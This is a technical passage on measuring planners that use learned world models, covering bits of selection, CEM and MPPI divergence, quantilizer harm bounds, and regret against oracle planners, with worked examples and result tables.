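| 0.001 | 2.00 | 0.0005 | 7.14 |

The first 3.5 bits remove almost all of the cost. The next two tenfold cuts in temperature add 2.0 and 1.7 bits but reduce the cost by almost nothing, because they narrow the distribution around an action that is already nearly right.

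The same temperature $\lambda$ can produce very different amounts of selection on two tasks, because $\lambda$ is in units of cost. Multiplying every cost by ten has the same effect on the weights as dividing $\lambda$ by ten. An engineer who wants a set amount of selection could instead choose the temperature at which $\ln K - H(w)$ equals a target.

*Information-Theoretic Adaptive Cooling for Deterministic MPPI via Entropy Feedback* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents a controller that adjusts temperature in a related way. Earlier methods multiply the temperature by a constant $\nu^2 < 1$ after each iteration, while this controller multiplies it by $\nu^2(1 - H(w)/\ln K)$. The term in brackets is the estimated divergence as a share of its cap, although the paper describes it in terms of entropy. When the weights are nearly equal, the planner is selecting little and the temperature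 falls steeply. As the divergence nears its cap, cooling slows to the constant rate of earlier methods.

A second rule slows the cooling when the entropy drops below the threshold needed for the paper's guarantee on sampling error. In one example, with 300 samples, an error tolerance of 0.5 and a 10% risk of exceeding it, the threshold is 4.57 nats out of a possible 5.70. The difference is 1.13 nats, so at that tolerance 300 samples can support only about 1.6 bits of selection per update, well below the 8.2-bit cap.

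Across 50 random scenes with one to five obstacles, Wang and colleagues' controller needed 4.4 iterations on average, against 5.7 with constant cooling, and reached a 15% lower cost. On a task with three obstacles, it reduced the median from 48 iterations to 13. It helped less on a task with a narrow corridor, where it succeeded in 22% of runs, against 16% with constant cooling. In the corridor and three-obstacle tasks, the planner has the exact dynamics of a point mass, so concentrating on the lowest-cost plan cannot exploit model errors. With a learned model, concentrating on that plan would also favor plans whose costs the model underestimates more strongly.

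Their controller shrinks the sampling spread along with the temperature, so the estimates from different iterations refer to different distributions. Adding them up would not give the divergence from the original base distribution.

### Counting bits in CEM

The standard CEM search on Push-T keeps 30 of 300 plans in each iteration. Keeping the top tenth of a distribution and drawing evenly from it amounts to $\log_2 10 = 3.3$ bits of selection. Over 30 iterations, this would add up to about 100 bits. Selecting the best plan from the same 9,000 rollouts in one step gives about 12 bits.

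The 100 bits are nominal. They would be correct if each iteration sampled from exactly the top tenth of the previous distribution, as multilevel splitting tries to do, but CEM samples from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance as the elites.

For example, suppose a plan is a single number, larger is always better, and the base is a standard normal distribution. The top tenth lies above 1.28, with a mean of 1.76 and a standard deviation of 0.41. A Gaussian with that mean and standard deviation diverges from the base by 2.9 bits, compared with 3.3 bits for the top tenth itself, and about one in eight draws from this Gaussian falls below 1.28.

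The loss per iteration looks small, but the spread shrinks by the same factor every time, so the mean moves less and less and, with unlimited samples, stalls at 2.98. After 30 iterations, the nominal count is 100 bits and the final Gaussian diverges from the base by 44 bits. The plan at its centre has only 9.4 rank bits, because about one random draw in 700 is at least as good. Random shooting with 9,000 draws would average 14 rank bits. CEM beats random shooting in problems with many dimensions, but even there neither the nominal count nor the divergence measures how good the plan is.

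### The divergence of the final Gaussian

An evaluator can calculate the divergence between CEM's final and initial distributions exactly. Lee gives the general formula for two Gaussians. When the initial distribution is standard normal and the final one has mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ in coordinate $i$, it reduces to

$$D = \frac12 \sum_{i=1}^{d} \left(\mu_i^2 + \sigma_i^2 - 1 - \ln \sigma_i^2\right) \text{ nats}$$

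The $\mu_i^2$ term measures how far the search has moved the plan, and the other terms measure how much it has narrowed the distribution. Once the $\sigma_i$ are small, halving one of them adds almost exactly one bit, so halving all of them in 50 dimensions adds about 50 bits.

Suppose only 10 of the 50 coordinates affect the outcome. CEM moves each of those to a mean of 1 and narrows it to a standard deviation of 0.1, which contributes 3.3 bits per coordinate, or 33 bits in total. If the other 40 keep their initial distribution, the total stays at 33. If they also narrow to 0.1 around zero, they add 104 bits, for a total of 138. The predicted costs and the rank bits are the same in both cases.

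CEM narrows its distribution even along coordinates that don't affect the cost. With 30 elites, the variance of such a coordinate is that of 30 random draws, which is on average slightly below the variance of the distribution they came from. The next iteration starts from the smaller spread and, on average, shrinks it again. If CEM calculates the variance as the elites' average squared distance from their mean, as in Lee's formula, 30 iterations add an average of 1.49 bits of divergence per irrelevant coordinate. In a 50-dimensional problem where no action affects the cost, the final Gaussian would end up 74 bits from the initial one.

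Those 74 bits describe a single run. Another seed would narrow the distribution around a different random point, and over many runs the draws would again have mean zero and variance one. The definition at the start of this section compares the base with the planner's choices over many seeds, so it would give a far smaller divergence, and the figure for a single run's Gaussian can't be used in its place.

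Lee notes that many CEM implementations set a minimum spread to stop the search from collapsing too early. A minimum of 0.1 limits the contribution of narrowing to 2.6 bits per coordinate, so most of the total may depend on this setting rather than on the difficulty of the task.

As Tian and colleagues noted, the released planners for these world models return the mean of the final Gaussian instead of sampling from it. The divergence of that Gaussian therefore describes a distribution of plans centered on the one the robot executes.

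If the world model is random and can give the same plan different scores, keeping a top percentage of plans doesn't maximize the expected score, as *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles* shows. Suppose half of the plans always score 5, and the other half score 10 one time in five and 0 otherwise, for an average of 2. The top tenth then consists entirely of the second type, which is worse on average. Keeping only that tenth is nominally 3.3 bits of selection, but just 1 bit comes from shifting the mix of plans from half-and-half to all of one type, and the other 2.3 bits come from selecting lucky evaluations.

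### Why deterministic planners score infinity

If $Q$ gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under $P$, the divergence is infinite. This happens with any planner that always returns the same sequence of continuous actions, because a continuous $P$ gives every single sequence zero probability. Gradient descent from a fixed starting plan is one such planner. Its divergence is infinite however good its final plan is, even after zero steps, when it returns the starting plan unchanged. CEM with a fixed random seed has the same problem.

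The random-shooting planner that always adds three fixed action sequences to its random ones also has infinite divergence if it has any chance of choosing one of the three.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the divergence is technically finite, but it is uninformative because it depends on the number format. In the common 32-bit format, a draw from the base distribution has about a one in $2^{25}$ chance of matching a given value just above 1, so a plan of 50 such values would score about 1,250 bits. With few discrete actions, the divergence is more reasonable but no more informative. A deterministic planner choosing among 1,024 equally likely plans scores 10 bits even if it always returns the worst one.

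Gradient descent has a finite divergence if it starts from a random plan, but the divergence keeps growing with the number of steps. Suppose the cost is bowl-shaped with its minimum at zero, and each step brings every coordinate 10% closer to it. If the initial plan is drawn from a standard normal in 50 dimensions, the divergence is 192 bits after 30 steps and grows by about 7.6 bits with each further step. Most of those further steps change the actions by amounts too small to matter.

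### Adding noise to the plan

One fix is to treat the planner's output as the centre of a Gaussian. Williams and colleagues do this because their controller sends steering and throttle commands to servomotors, which reach their targets only approximately. They therefore model the actual inputs as the commands plus Gaussian noise. If the base distribution is the same Gaussian centred on zero, the formula reduces to half the sum of the squared commands, each measured in units of the noise's standard deviation. This is the usual penalty on control effort, and it is finite for every finite plan.

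The divergence depends heavily on how much noise the evaluator adds. For a plan of 50 numbers, each lying one base standard deviation from zero, it is 36 bits if the noise has the same standard deviation as the base, 166 bits if it has a tenth of that, and 332 bits if it has a hundredth. On a physical robot, the evaluator could match the noise to measured actuator noise, but a simulator that executes every action exactly has no actuator noise to measure.

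Noise as wide as the base also makes the metric measure how large the commands are. Standing still scores zero bits even if it is the only successful plan and the base almost never produces it, and a violent movement scores many bits even if it is pointless.

MPPI's trade-off suggests another repair, which is to calculate the smallest divergence that would achieve the planner's average predicted cost, instead of the divergence of the planner's own distribution. A distribution of the $Q^*$ form achieves this minimum, at the temperature that gives the same average cost. The minimum isn't affected by narrowing along irrelevant actions and is finite for most deterministic planners. It also can't exceed the rank bits of a deterministic planner's plan, because drawing evenly from all base plans that are at least as good would do at least as well on average. This version does depend on value, so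 an evaluator could calculate it with predicted or realized costs.

### Measuring outcomes instead of plans

A third option is to compare distributions of outcomes. Many plans can lead to the same outcome, so this comparison excludes differences between plans that don't affect the outcome. Passing two distributions through the same process can't increase the divergence between them, so the divergence between the outcome distributions is at most the divergence between the plan distributions. Mroueh relies on this general result, known as the data processing inequality.

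Success and failure are the simplest outcomes. In Zhang and Li's PointMaze tests, 9.7% of plans from CEM's starting distribution reached the goal, compared with 44% of the plans that ranked first out of 64. The divergence between those two success rates is

$$0.44 \log_2\frac{0.44}{0.097} + 0.56 \log_2\frac{0.56}{0.903} = 0.57 \text{ bits}$$

Choosing the best of 64 plans is 4.6 bits of selection when measured over plans. Perfect selection from the same plans would have succeeded 80% of the time, which is 2.0 bits when measured over success and failure. The drop from 4.6 to 2.0 bits comes from recording only whether a plan succeeded, and the rest of the gap comes from the world model's ranking.

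The outcome version of the divergence still doesn't show whether the planner did better or worse than random sampling. A planner that never reached the goal would score 0.15 bits, because it fails more reliably than a random draw, so an evaluator has to report the success rates too. Outcomes also need to be coarse, because if the simulator is deterministic and the outcome is an exact final position, a deterministic planner's divergence is usually infinite again.

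### Limiting harm with a quantilizer

Measuring how far a planner departs from its base distribution can support a limit on harm that the planner's score leaves out, which neither rank bits nor regret can do. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes Jessica Taylor's proposal for a quantilizer, which ranks actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution. Its divergence from the base is $\log_2(1/q)$, so a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ has a divergence of 6.6 bits.

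A quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times the base's, because it makes no action more than $1/q$ times as likely as the base does. With $q = 0.1$, expected harm can rise at most tenfold, and with $q = 0.01$ at most a hundredfold. Taylor also proved that quantilizing is the best strategy among those that limit expected harm in this way. The bound requires that harm is never negative, so that unexpected benefits can't cancel it. It doesn't depend on which actions are harmful, so it still holds when the world model or the cost function is wrong.

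The guarantee depends on the largest ratio $q(V)/p(V)$, so a small average isn't enough. A planner could sample from the base distribution 99% of the time and otherwise execute a disastrous plan that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the base. Its divergence would be only about 0.2 bits, but the disastrous plan would be ten million times more likely than under the base. Rank bits don't provide the guarantee either, because a single harmful plan can have any rank.

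Random shooting executes one of $N$ plans drawn from the base, so its expected harm is at most the total expected harm of all $N$ plans, which is $N$ times the base's. With 9,000 plans, the limit is 9,000 times the base's expected harm, or 100 times if the planner picks at random from the best 90. CEM has no comparable limit after its first iteration because its later plans don't come from the base. MPPI has none because it executes an average of plans, which may be unlike any plan the base would produce.

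The guarantee's usefulness depends on the base distribution. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them. A planner's sampling distribution has no such connection to safe behaviour. If random arm movements knock over a nearby glass 2% of the time, the upper bound on the probability that a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ knocks it over is 200%, so the guarantee provides no protection.

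Hard tasks make this worse. In Zhang and Li's tests, about one in 900 plans from CEM's starting distribution solved Push-T. To succeed every time, a planner has to make some plans at least 900 times as likely, so its harm limit can't be tighter than 900-fold. On Wall, the minimum increase is about 4,600-fold from CEM's starting distribution and about 220-fold from recorded actions. A base distribution that succeeds more often therefore allows a tighter limit, provided it isn't also more harmful.

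Taylor also showed that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Replanning causes a similar problem. If a robot plans twice in an episode with $q = 0.1$, harm that depends on both plans together can become up to 100 times more likely, and with five plans, up to 100,000 times.

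## Regret against a planner that knows the true dynamics

Regret compares a planner with an oracle planner, which knows the true dynamics, whereas bits of selection compare it with random choice. If value is measured by success, regret is the oracle's success rate minus the planner's, in percentage points.

A regret figure means nothing until the evaluator names the oracle, because a planner can be better in several ways.

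- **Better search, same model.** This oracle uses the deployed planner's world model and cost but searches them more thoroughly.
- **Same search, true dynamics.** The evaluator keeps the search procedure and its budget and replaces the world model with the simulator.
- **Optimal policy.** A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the optimal one achieves the highest realized value possible.

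Suppose there are only four plans.

| Plan | Predicted value | Realized value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 4 |
| C | 12 | 2 |
| D | 8 | 8 |

The deployed planner has time to score only B and D. It picks B, whose true value is 4. A planner that scored all four plans in the same model would pick C, whose true value is 2, so regret against that oracle is −2. A planner that scored B and D with the true dynamics would pick D, so regret against it is 4. The optimal policy picks A, so regret against it is 6.

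### Splitting regret into three terms

Write $J$ for realized value, $J'$ for predicted value, $a^*$ for the plan with the highest realized value and $a$ for the plan the planner chose. Adding and subtracting $J'(a^*)$ and $J'(a)$ splits the regret against the optimal policy:

$$J(a^*) - J(a) = \underbrace{[J(a^*) - J'(a^*)]}_{\text{underrating}} + \underbrace{[J'(a^*) - J'(a)]}_{\text{search shortfall}} + \underbrace{[J'(a) - J(a)]}_{\text{optimism}}$$

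Underrating is how far the model undervalues the best plan. Search shortfall is how much lower the chosen plan scores in the model than the best plan. The last term is the chosen plan's optimism.

In the example, $a^*$ is A and $a$ is B, so the regret is (10 − 7) + (7 − 9) + (9 − 4) = 3 − 2 + 5 = 6. The search shortfall is negative because B scores higher in the model than A, the plan that is really best. The planner would still have picked B if it had also scored A, so the regret comes entirely from the model's errors. If more search leads the planner to C, the regret rises to 3 − 5 + 10 = 8.

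A positive search shortfall means that the planner missed a plan with a higher predicted value than the one it chose. Suppose the planner had instead returned a fifth plan with a predicted and realized value of 5. Its regret would be 3 + 2 + 0 = 5, and adding A to its candidates would have fixed the mistake, because A has a predicted value of 7. Evaluators can run this test on a real planner by scoring a known good plan in the model and checking whether its predicted value is higher than that of the planner's choice.

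A planner can have a negative search shortfall without having searched thoroughly. The planner in the example did well enough to beat A, but it never scored C, which has the highest score under the model.

The best plan $a^*$ is usually unknown, but the identity holds algebraically for any reference plan, so an evaluator can replace $a^*$ with a recorded demonstration and split the regret against that. The two kinds of value must be in the same units. Latent distance to the goal and success rate are not, so the identity applies to regret in latent cost but not directly to regret in success.

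Model error affects the choice of plan only if it differs between plans. Adding 5 to the model's estimate of every plan's value raises optimism by 5, lowers underrating by 5 and leaves regret unchanged. A planner can therefore be very optimistic and have no regret.

### How model error grows with the horizon

*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) uses the same split to bound regret. If a planner finds the model's best plan, its search shortfall can't be above zero, so its regret is at most underrating plus optimism. Each of these is the model's error on a single plan, so regret is at most twice the model's largest error in predicted value.

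The simulation lemma limits that error. Kearns and Singh introduced it in 2002, in work on how learning agents should explore. Suppose that each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and that a reward $t$ steps ahead counts $\gamma^t$ times as much as an immediate one. The model's expected reward is off by at most $\epsilon_R$ in any state. Its next-state probabilities are off by at most $\epsilon_T$, summing the absolute differences over all possible next states, so it puts at most $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability in the wrong place. Then for any policy and starting state,

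$$|V - \hat V| \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $V$ is the policy's realized value and $\hat V$ its predicted value. The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter. Errors in the reward grow in proportion to it, while errors in the dynamics grow with its square, because a wrong state at one step also spoils the predicted rewards at every later step. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) likewise concludes that reward errors are the less serious kind.

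Lobel and Parr show that this bound is very loose over long horizons. It lets the model misplace another $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They track the share on which model and world still agree, which after $t$ steps is at least $(1-\epsilon_T/2)^t$. The bound they arrive at equals the original one multiplied by

$$\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma+\gamma\,\epsilon_T/2}$$

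They also construct a two-state example whose error equals the new bound, so no tighter bound holds without further assumptions. With correct rewards, the two bounds compare as follows.

| Effective horizon | Probability misplaced per step | Largest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1% | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 100 | 5% | 100 | 495 | 83.2 |

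In the second row, even the tight bound allows an error of half the maximum return. The bound on regret is twice as large, so it guarantees almost nothing.

The planners in this literature mostly score only the end of a rollout, which helps limit regret. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) covers a planner that simulates $H$ steps and then evaluates the result on a scale from 0 to 1. The error in predicted value is at most the evaluation error plus $H$ times the probability misplaced per step, so the bound grows linearly with $H$. With 1% misplaced per step and perfect evaluation, regret among the candidates is at most 0.1 after five steps and 0.5 after 25. Regret is zero if the best candidate's true value exceeds the runner-up's by more than twice the error.

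Misplaced probability is an awkward measure for a deterministic world model, though, because if the predicted state differs even slightly from the real one, all of the probability is in the wrong place. Bounds based on distance are more informative. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, study models whose states are networks of connected nodes, but their basic recursion is general. If every step adds an error of at most $\epsilon$ and multiplies the existing error by at most $L$, a rollout that starts from the right state is off by at most $\epsilon(L^k-1)/(L-1)$ after $k$ steps. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $L = 1.2$, the bound is 0.07 after five steps and 4.7 after 25. With $L = 0.9$, it never exceeds 0.1.

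A model's average error on test data is not a direct substitute for these worst cases. In the version of the lemma in *Model-based RL as a Minimalist Approach to Horizon-Free and Second-Order Bounds* (2024), errors count only in the states a policy actually visits, and only to the extent that they change the predicted value of the next state. The version in *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* adds a term for how far the policy departs from the one that collected the training data, which can be a long way for a planner that searches widely.

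### The same search with exact dynamics

Replacing the world model with the simulator can show, at least in principle, how much regret model error causes on a particular task, which worst-case bounds can't. Gao, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *IMWM* for LeWM's planner on Two-Room and Cube. For every candidate plan, they ran the actions in the simulator, encoded the resulting image and measured its latent distance to the goal. They kept the same encoder, cost and CEM settings (300 plans and 30 iterations).

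| | Learned model | Exact dynamics | Regret against exact dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room | 87.7% | 85.5% | −2.2 points |
| Cube | 66.2% | 76.8% | 10.6 points |

Each figure averages 600 episodes. Perfect prediction made the planner slightly worse on Two-Room. It helped on Cube, but the planner still failed in nearly a quarter of episodes. The goals in this benchmark come from recorded episodes, so an optimal policy should reach all of them. Compared with that policy, the planner using the learned model has a regret of 12.3 points on Two-Room and 33.8 on Cube.

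With exact dynamics, predicted and realized latent cost are equal for every plan, so underrating and optimism vanish. The remaining failures must come from the search or the cost. Gao and colleagues attribute them to the search. The planner ran twice in each episode, and they logged CEM's population of plans each time. In 86 of the 87 failed episodes on Two-Room and 127 of the 139 on Cube, neither population contained a plan that reached the goal. When a population contained one, the latent cost almost always ranked a successful plan first.

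This evidence is weaker than it looks. In the populations with any successful plans, about 93% to 95% of the plans succeeded. Random plans would be unlikely to succeed that often, so the logs probably show CEM after it had settled on one region. If so, a population could have no successful plans either because the early samples missed the goal by bad luck or because the cost steered the search away from it.

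### A limit on blind search

Gao and colleagues also prove that a finite search can fail however good the model is. In their problem, a plan is a point in the $m$-dimensional unit cube $[0,1]^m$. Plans within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a hidden target succeed and cost 0, and all other plans have the same positive cost. The planner may score up to $n$ plans, choosing each one in light of the earlier scores, and then returns a final plan. If the target is equally likely to be anywhere in the cube, then

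$$\Pr[\text{any scored or returned plan succeeds}] \le (n+1)\,c_m\,\varepsilon^m$$

where $c_m$ is the volume of the $m$-dimensional ball of radius 1. Until a plan succeeds, every score is the same, so the planner learns nothing about where to look next. Its $n+1$ guesses can cover at most $n+1$ balls' worth of the cube.

The theorem applies this to CEM, which samples $N$ plans in each of $T$ iterations, so $n = NT$. For every budget $(N, T)$ and every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, there exist an $\varepsilon > 0$ and a target for which CEM's final plan succeeds with probability at most $\delta$. The bound doesn't depend on the quality of the world model, because the problem assumes a cost that perfectly separates success from failure.

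The bound can be restated in bits. If the base distribution is uniform over the cube, a success takes $b = -\log_2(c_m\varepsilon^m)$ rank bits, or more if the ball extends outside the cube. The right-hand side is then $(n+1)\,2^{-b}$. A search with 9,000 rollouts provides $\log_2 9{,}001 = 13.1$ bits. If a success takes 20 bits, the chance of finding one is at most 0.9%, and each further bit halves this limit. Random shooting already performs at about this limit, so CEM's repeated refitting doesn't help on such a problem.

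Gao and colleagues present the theorem as a worst case, and real tasks are much easier. In 50 dimensions, the largest ball that fits inside the unit cube fills only about $2^{-92}$ of it, so 9,000 guesses would almost certainly miss it. Yet LeWM's planner searches a 50-dimensional space on Two-Room and usually succeeds. Many different plans reach the goal, and the latent cost often falls as plans get closer, so CEM can improve its plans long before any of them succeeds. The theorem doesn't establish why CEM failed in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

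### An oracle that looks too few steps ahead

The weak point of the oracle in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar, 2026) is its rollout length. The paper's planner controls a simulated robot arm on sixteen Meta-World tasks, such as opening a drawer or pushing an object. It looks five control steps ahead, executes one and plans again. Its target is a state some distance ahead in an expert demonstration, and the target moves forward as the robot makes progress.

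With the simulator in place of the world model, so that the dynamics were exact, the planner succeeded in 92% of episodes when the target was five steps ahead, but in only 41% when it was twenty steps ahead. Whenever it succeeded with the farther target, it also succeeded with the nearer one, and in another 165 of the 320 episodes it succeeded only with the nearer one. The farther target is harder because a five-step rollout can't reach it, so the planner has to pick the plan that ends closest to it, which may not be the right one. To grasp an object, for example, the gripper may first have to move around it, which increases the distance to the target.

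The learned model, which uses a video encoder called V-JEPA 2.1, succeeded in 76% of episodes with the nearer target and 40% with the farther one. Its regret against the simulator fell from 16 points to about 1 because the oracle's success rate dropped even more than the learned model's. The small regret with the farther target is therefore not evidence that the world model is nearly perfect.

On a subset of eight tasks, with the target twenty steps ahead, Alrasheed and colleagues also varied the rollout length.

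| Rollout and candidates per iteration | Learned model | Exact dynamics | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps, 100 candidates | 16.9% | 3.8% | −13.1 points |
| 20 steps, 25 candidates | 29.4% | 46.3% | 16.9 points |
| 20 steps, 100 candidates | 36.9% | 55.0% | 18.1 points |

The first two rows use the same amount of computation. The learned planner does better in the second, but regret changes sign because the longer rollout helps the oracle far more.

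These comparisons change the cost function as well as the predictor. The simulator planner scores plans by the true distance of the hand and objects from their target positions, while the learned planner uses the angle between latent states. Part of the regret in every row may come from this difference.

### An oracle with a misleading cost

*Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) separates the cost from the dynamics by changing one at a time. The paper starts with LeWM's usual cost, the squared straight-line distance between latent states, and computes it with the agent at every possible position in Two-Room. Close to the goal, the cost rises with distance, as it should. Farther away, it levels off, and some regions have a lower cost than their surroundings. A planner can get stuck in these regions.

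Their alternative is a graph cost. They encode 5,000 training images and link each one to nearby images in latent space. A plan's cost is the length of the shortest path through these links from its predicted final state to the goal. On Two-Room, a route that cuts through the wall in latent space then counts as long, because few or no links cross the wall.

They tested each cost with both the learned predictor and the simulator, on 100 start-and-goal pairs per setting. The goal distance is the number of recorded steps between start and goal.

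| Task, goal distance | Straight-line cost, learned | Straight-line cost, simulator | Graph cost, learned | Graph cost, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-Room, 25 | 92% | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-Room, 50 | 65% | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| Two-Room, 75 | 24% | 19% | 94% | 100% |
| Cube, 25 | 44% | 56% | 59% | 76% |
| Cube, 50 | 44% | 52% | 53% | 71% |
| Cube, 100 | 31% | 38% | 50% | 74% |
| Push-T, 25 | 90% | 94% | 88% | 95% |
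| Push-T, 50 | 43% | 58% | 61% | 84% |
| Push-T, 100 | 14% | 13% | 28% | 36% |

With the straight-line cost, exact dynamics lowered success on Two-Room at all three distances. This matches the small drop Gao and colleagues found. At a distance of 25, the planner succeeded with only one of the two predictors on 14 pairs, and on 11 of those it was the learned one. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 6% of the time, so the harm is plausible but not certain.

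You et al. offer a possible reason. In those 11 episodes, the simulator planner stopped beside the doorway, where the true cost rises before it falls on the way to the goal. The planner correctly predicted that moving on would raise the cost, so it stayed put. The learned model's errors may have made moving on appear to lower the cost, so that the agent got through by luck.

The Two-Room results also suggest that Gao and colleagues' diagnosis of "search failure" may be too simple. With the graph cost and exact dynamics, the same CEM search solved every pair, so its budget was large enough when the cost guided it correctly. With the straight-line cost and learned model, quadrupling the number of candidates added at most 3.2 points on any task. But Gao and colleagues raised Two-Room success from 87.7% to 98.2% with the same cost and model by starting CEM from an action sequence taken from a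 similar demonstration. A good starting point can therefore make up for a bad cost.

Singh (2026), in *The Objective Is the Bottleneck*, reaches a similar conclusion without a simulator oracle. In a reproduction of LeWM on Two-Room, the planner reached 26% of goals 100 steps away. Singh left the world model unchanged and replaced the latent distance with a small network that estimates how many steps separate two images. Success rose to 98%. The world model's predictions were already good enough. Over a 75-step rollout, three times the planning horizon, its error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing moved.

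### Choosing an oracle that sets an upper bound

An oracle planner that knows the true dynamics is still limited by its search, horizon and cost function, so a learned planner's regret against it can be negative. On Two-Room at a distance of 75, the learned model with the graph cost succeeded on 94% of pairs and the simulator with the straight-line cost succeeded on 19%, which gives the learned planner a regret of −75 points. Gao and colleagues' full method, which adds a learned score to the demonstration-based start, has a regret of −13.7 points on Two-Room and −17.9 on Cube against their exact-dynamics planner.

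Near-zero regret is more likely to mislead than negative regret because it looks like a good result. On Push-T at a distance of 100, the ordinary LeWM planner succeeded on 14% of pairs. Its regret was −1 point against the simulator with the same cost, but 22 points against the simulator with the graph cost. The recorded episodes reached these goals in half the steps the planner may use, so nearly 100% success should be possible, and regret against that ceiling would be about 86 points. The exact ceiling is uncertain because You et al. start every episode at rest, unlike some of the recordings.

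When the optimal policy is unknown, an evaluator can measure regret against the best realized value from any available source, such as a demonstration, a simulator search or another planner. The optimal value is at least as high, so the measured regret is a lower bound on the true regret.

Regret against an exact-dynamics planner is still useful for measuring how much a better predictor would gain with everything else held fixed, but that gain depends on what else is fixed. On Cube at a distance of 100, exact dynamics add 7 points with the straight-line cost and 24 with the graph cost, so no single number of points on this task is due to model error. Changing both the dynamics and the cost adds 43 points, compared with 26 if the separate gains added up.

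To serve as an oracle, the simulator must also return to exactly the same state before it tries each candidate, which is difficult when objects are touching. Gao et al. dropped Push-T from their comparison because the physics engine carried contact information over from one candidate to the next. Their workaround changed the physics so much that the ordinary planner's success rate fell from 94% to 30%. You et al. restart the simulator for each candidate and replay every action executed so far, which is slower but keeps the physics intact.

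## Regret against a better search of the same model

If an oracle planner shares the deployed planner's world model, the evaluator doesn't have to reset a simulator for every candidate and only executes the plan the oracle finally picks. Sharing the model also helps isolate the effect of the search, because if the predictor, the cost function and the number of rollouts stay the same, any difference in success comes from how each planner uses its rollouts.

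It is difficult to decide what makes one search better than another. In the four-plan example, regret against a planner that scored every plan in the model was −2, because the more thorough search picked a worse plan. Two studies from November 2026 use different tests. Yin and colleagues compare searches by how often their plans succeed when executed. *Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a failed search missed a working plan that the model scores better than every plan the planner tried.

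### Search error and model error

Let $M$ be a world model together with its cost function, and let $B$ be the budget, meaning the rollouts per planning round and the schedule for replanning. Let $F(M,P)$ be the share of episodes in which planner $P$ fails. Yin and colleagues define model error as the lowest failure rate of any planner that uses only the model, its cost and the budget. Search error is the rest of the released planner's failure rate. With $P_0$ for the released planner and $\Pi(M,B)$ for the set of permitted planners,

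$$E_{\text{model}} = \inf_{P \in \Pi(M,B)} F(M,P), \qquad E_{\text{search}} = F(M,P_0) - E_{\text{model}}$$

Nobody can calculate the lowest failure rate over every possible search procedure. But any single permitted planner $P_1$ fails at least that often, so

$$E_{\text{model}} \le F(M,P_1), \qquad E_{\text{search}} \ge F(M,P_0) - F(M,P_1)$$

The right-hand side of the second inequality is the released planner's regret against $P_1$, with success as the measure of value. Suppose the released planner fails in 10% of episodes and another planner fails in 6%. Then model error is at most 6%, and search error is at least 4 points, or 40% of the released planner's failures. These bounds hold regardless of why the second planner does better. A planner that does worse than the released one gives no useful bound.

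The definition must limit which planners count, because a planner could otherwise ignore the model, reach every goal by other means, and bring every model's error to zero. Yin and colleagues therefore exclude trained policies, simulators, second learned models and hand-written controllers that read the raw observations. A permitted planner must also use the same algorithm on every task, so it can't store solutions to the test tasks or pick a lucky random seed for each.

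Model error also includes failures caused by a bad cost function or by a budget too small for any planner. Search error includes missed plans, but also cases where the planner returns a plan that is unlike the training data and that the model scores too highly. If another planner with the same model would avoid this failure, it counts as search error, even though the model scored a bad plan above a good one.

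### Rate-matched CEM

To get a useful bound, Yin and colleagues needed a planner that beats the released CEM without extra rollouts. They found one by comparing how CEM samples actions with how the training data looks.

DINO-WM's predictor reads actions in blocks of five. In the Push-T training data, neighbouring actions have a correlation of 0.87, so the five actions in a block mostly point the same way. The released CEM draws them independently. For one coordinate of a block with actions $a_1,\dots,a_5$ and mean $\bar a$,

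$$\sum_{j=1}^{5} a_j^2 = 5\bar a^2 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}(a_j - \bar a)^2$$

If each action is independent noise with variance $s^2$, the total on the left averages $5s^2$. The mean has variance $s^2/5$, so the first term on the right averages $s^2$. Block means therefore account for one fifth of the exploration noise, but 79% of the variance in the training data. Refitting the distribution to the elites doesn't correct this, because CEM changes the means and variances but still draws the actions in a block independently.

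Rate-matched CEM draws one action per block and repeats it five times. On Push-T it searches over 10 numbers instead of 50, with the same 9,000 rollouts, cost function and rule for choosing elites. The block length comes from the model's training, so it needs no tuning.

Holding the action constant within each block rules out most of the plans that the released planner could find, but apparently few of the useful ones. Yin and colleagues took 21 recorded Push-T trajectories from the validation data and replaced every block of actions with its mean. All 21 still reached the state recorded 25 steps later. Their median cost under the model was 0.13, the same as for the original recordings, compared with 1.93 for random plans.

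### How many failures a better search avoids

Yin and colleagues ran both planners on three tasks with DINO-WM, JEPA-WMs and DDP-WM, a newer model that keeps DINO-WM's encoder and data but has a different predictor. Over 1,188 episodes, failures fell from 135 with the released planner to 61 with the other, so at least 55% of the released planner's failures were search error.

| Task | Failures, released CEM | Failures, rate-matched CEM | Regret against rate-matched CEM | Search error, share of failures |
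|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 65 | 43 | 5.6 points | at least 34% |
| Wall | 48 | 13 | 8.8 points | at least 73% |
| PointMaze | 22 | 5 | 4.3 points | at least 77% |
| All | 135 | 61 | 6.2 points | at least 55% |

These are estimates from a finite number of episodes. At 95% confidence, the overall share is at least 38%, or about 42% if the calculation accounts for both planners attempting the same episodes. For Wall and PointMaze together, the estimate is 74%, with a 95% lower limit of 53%.

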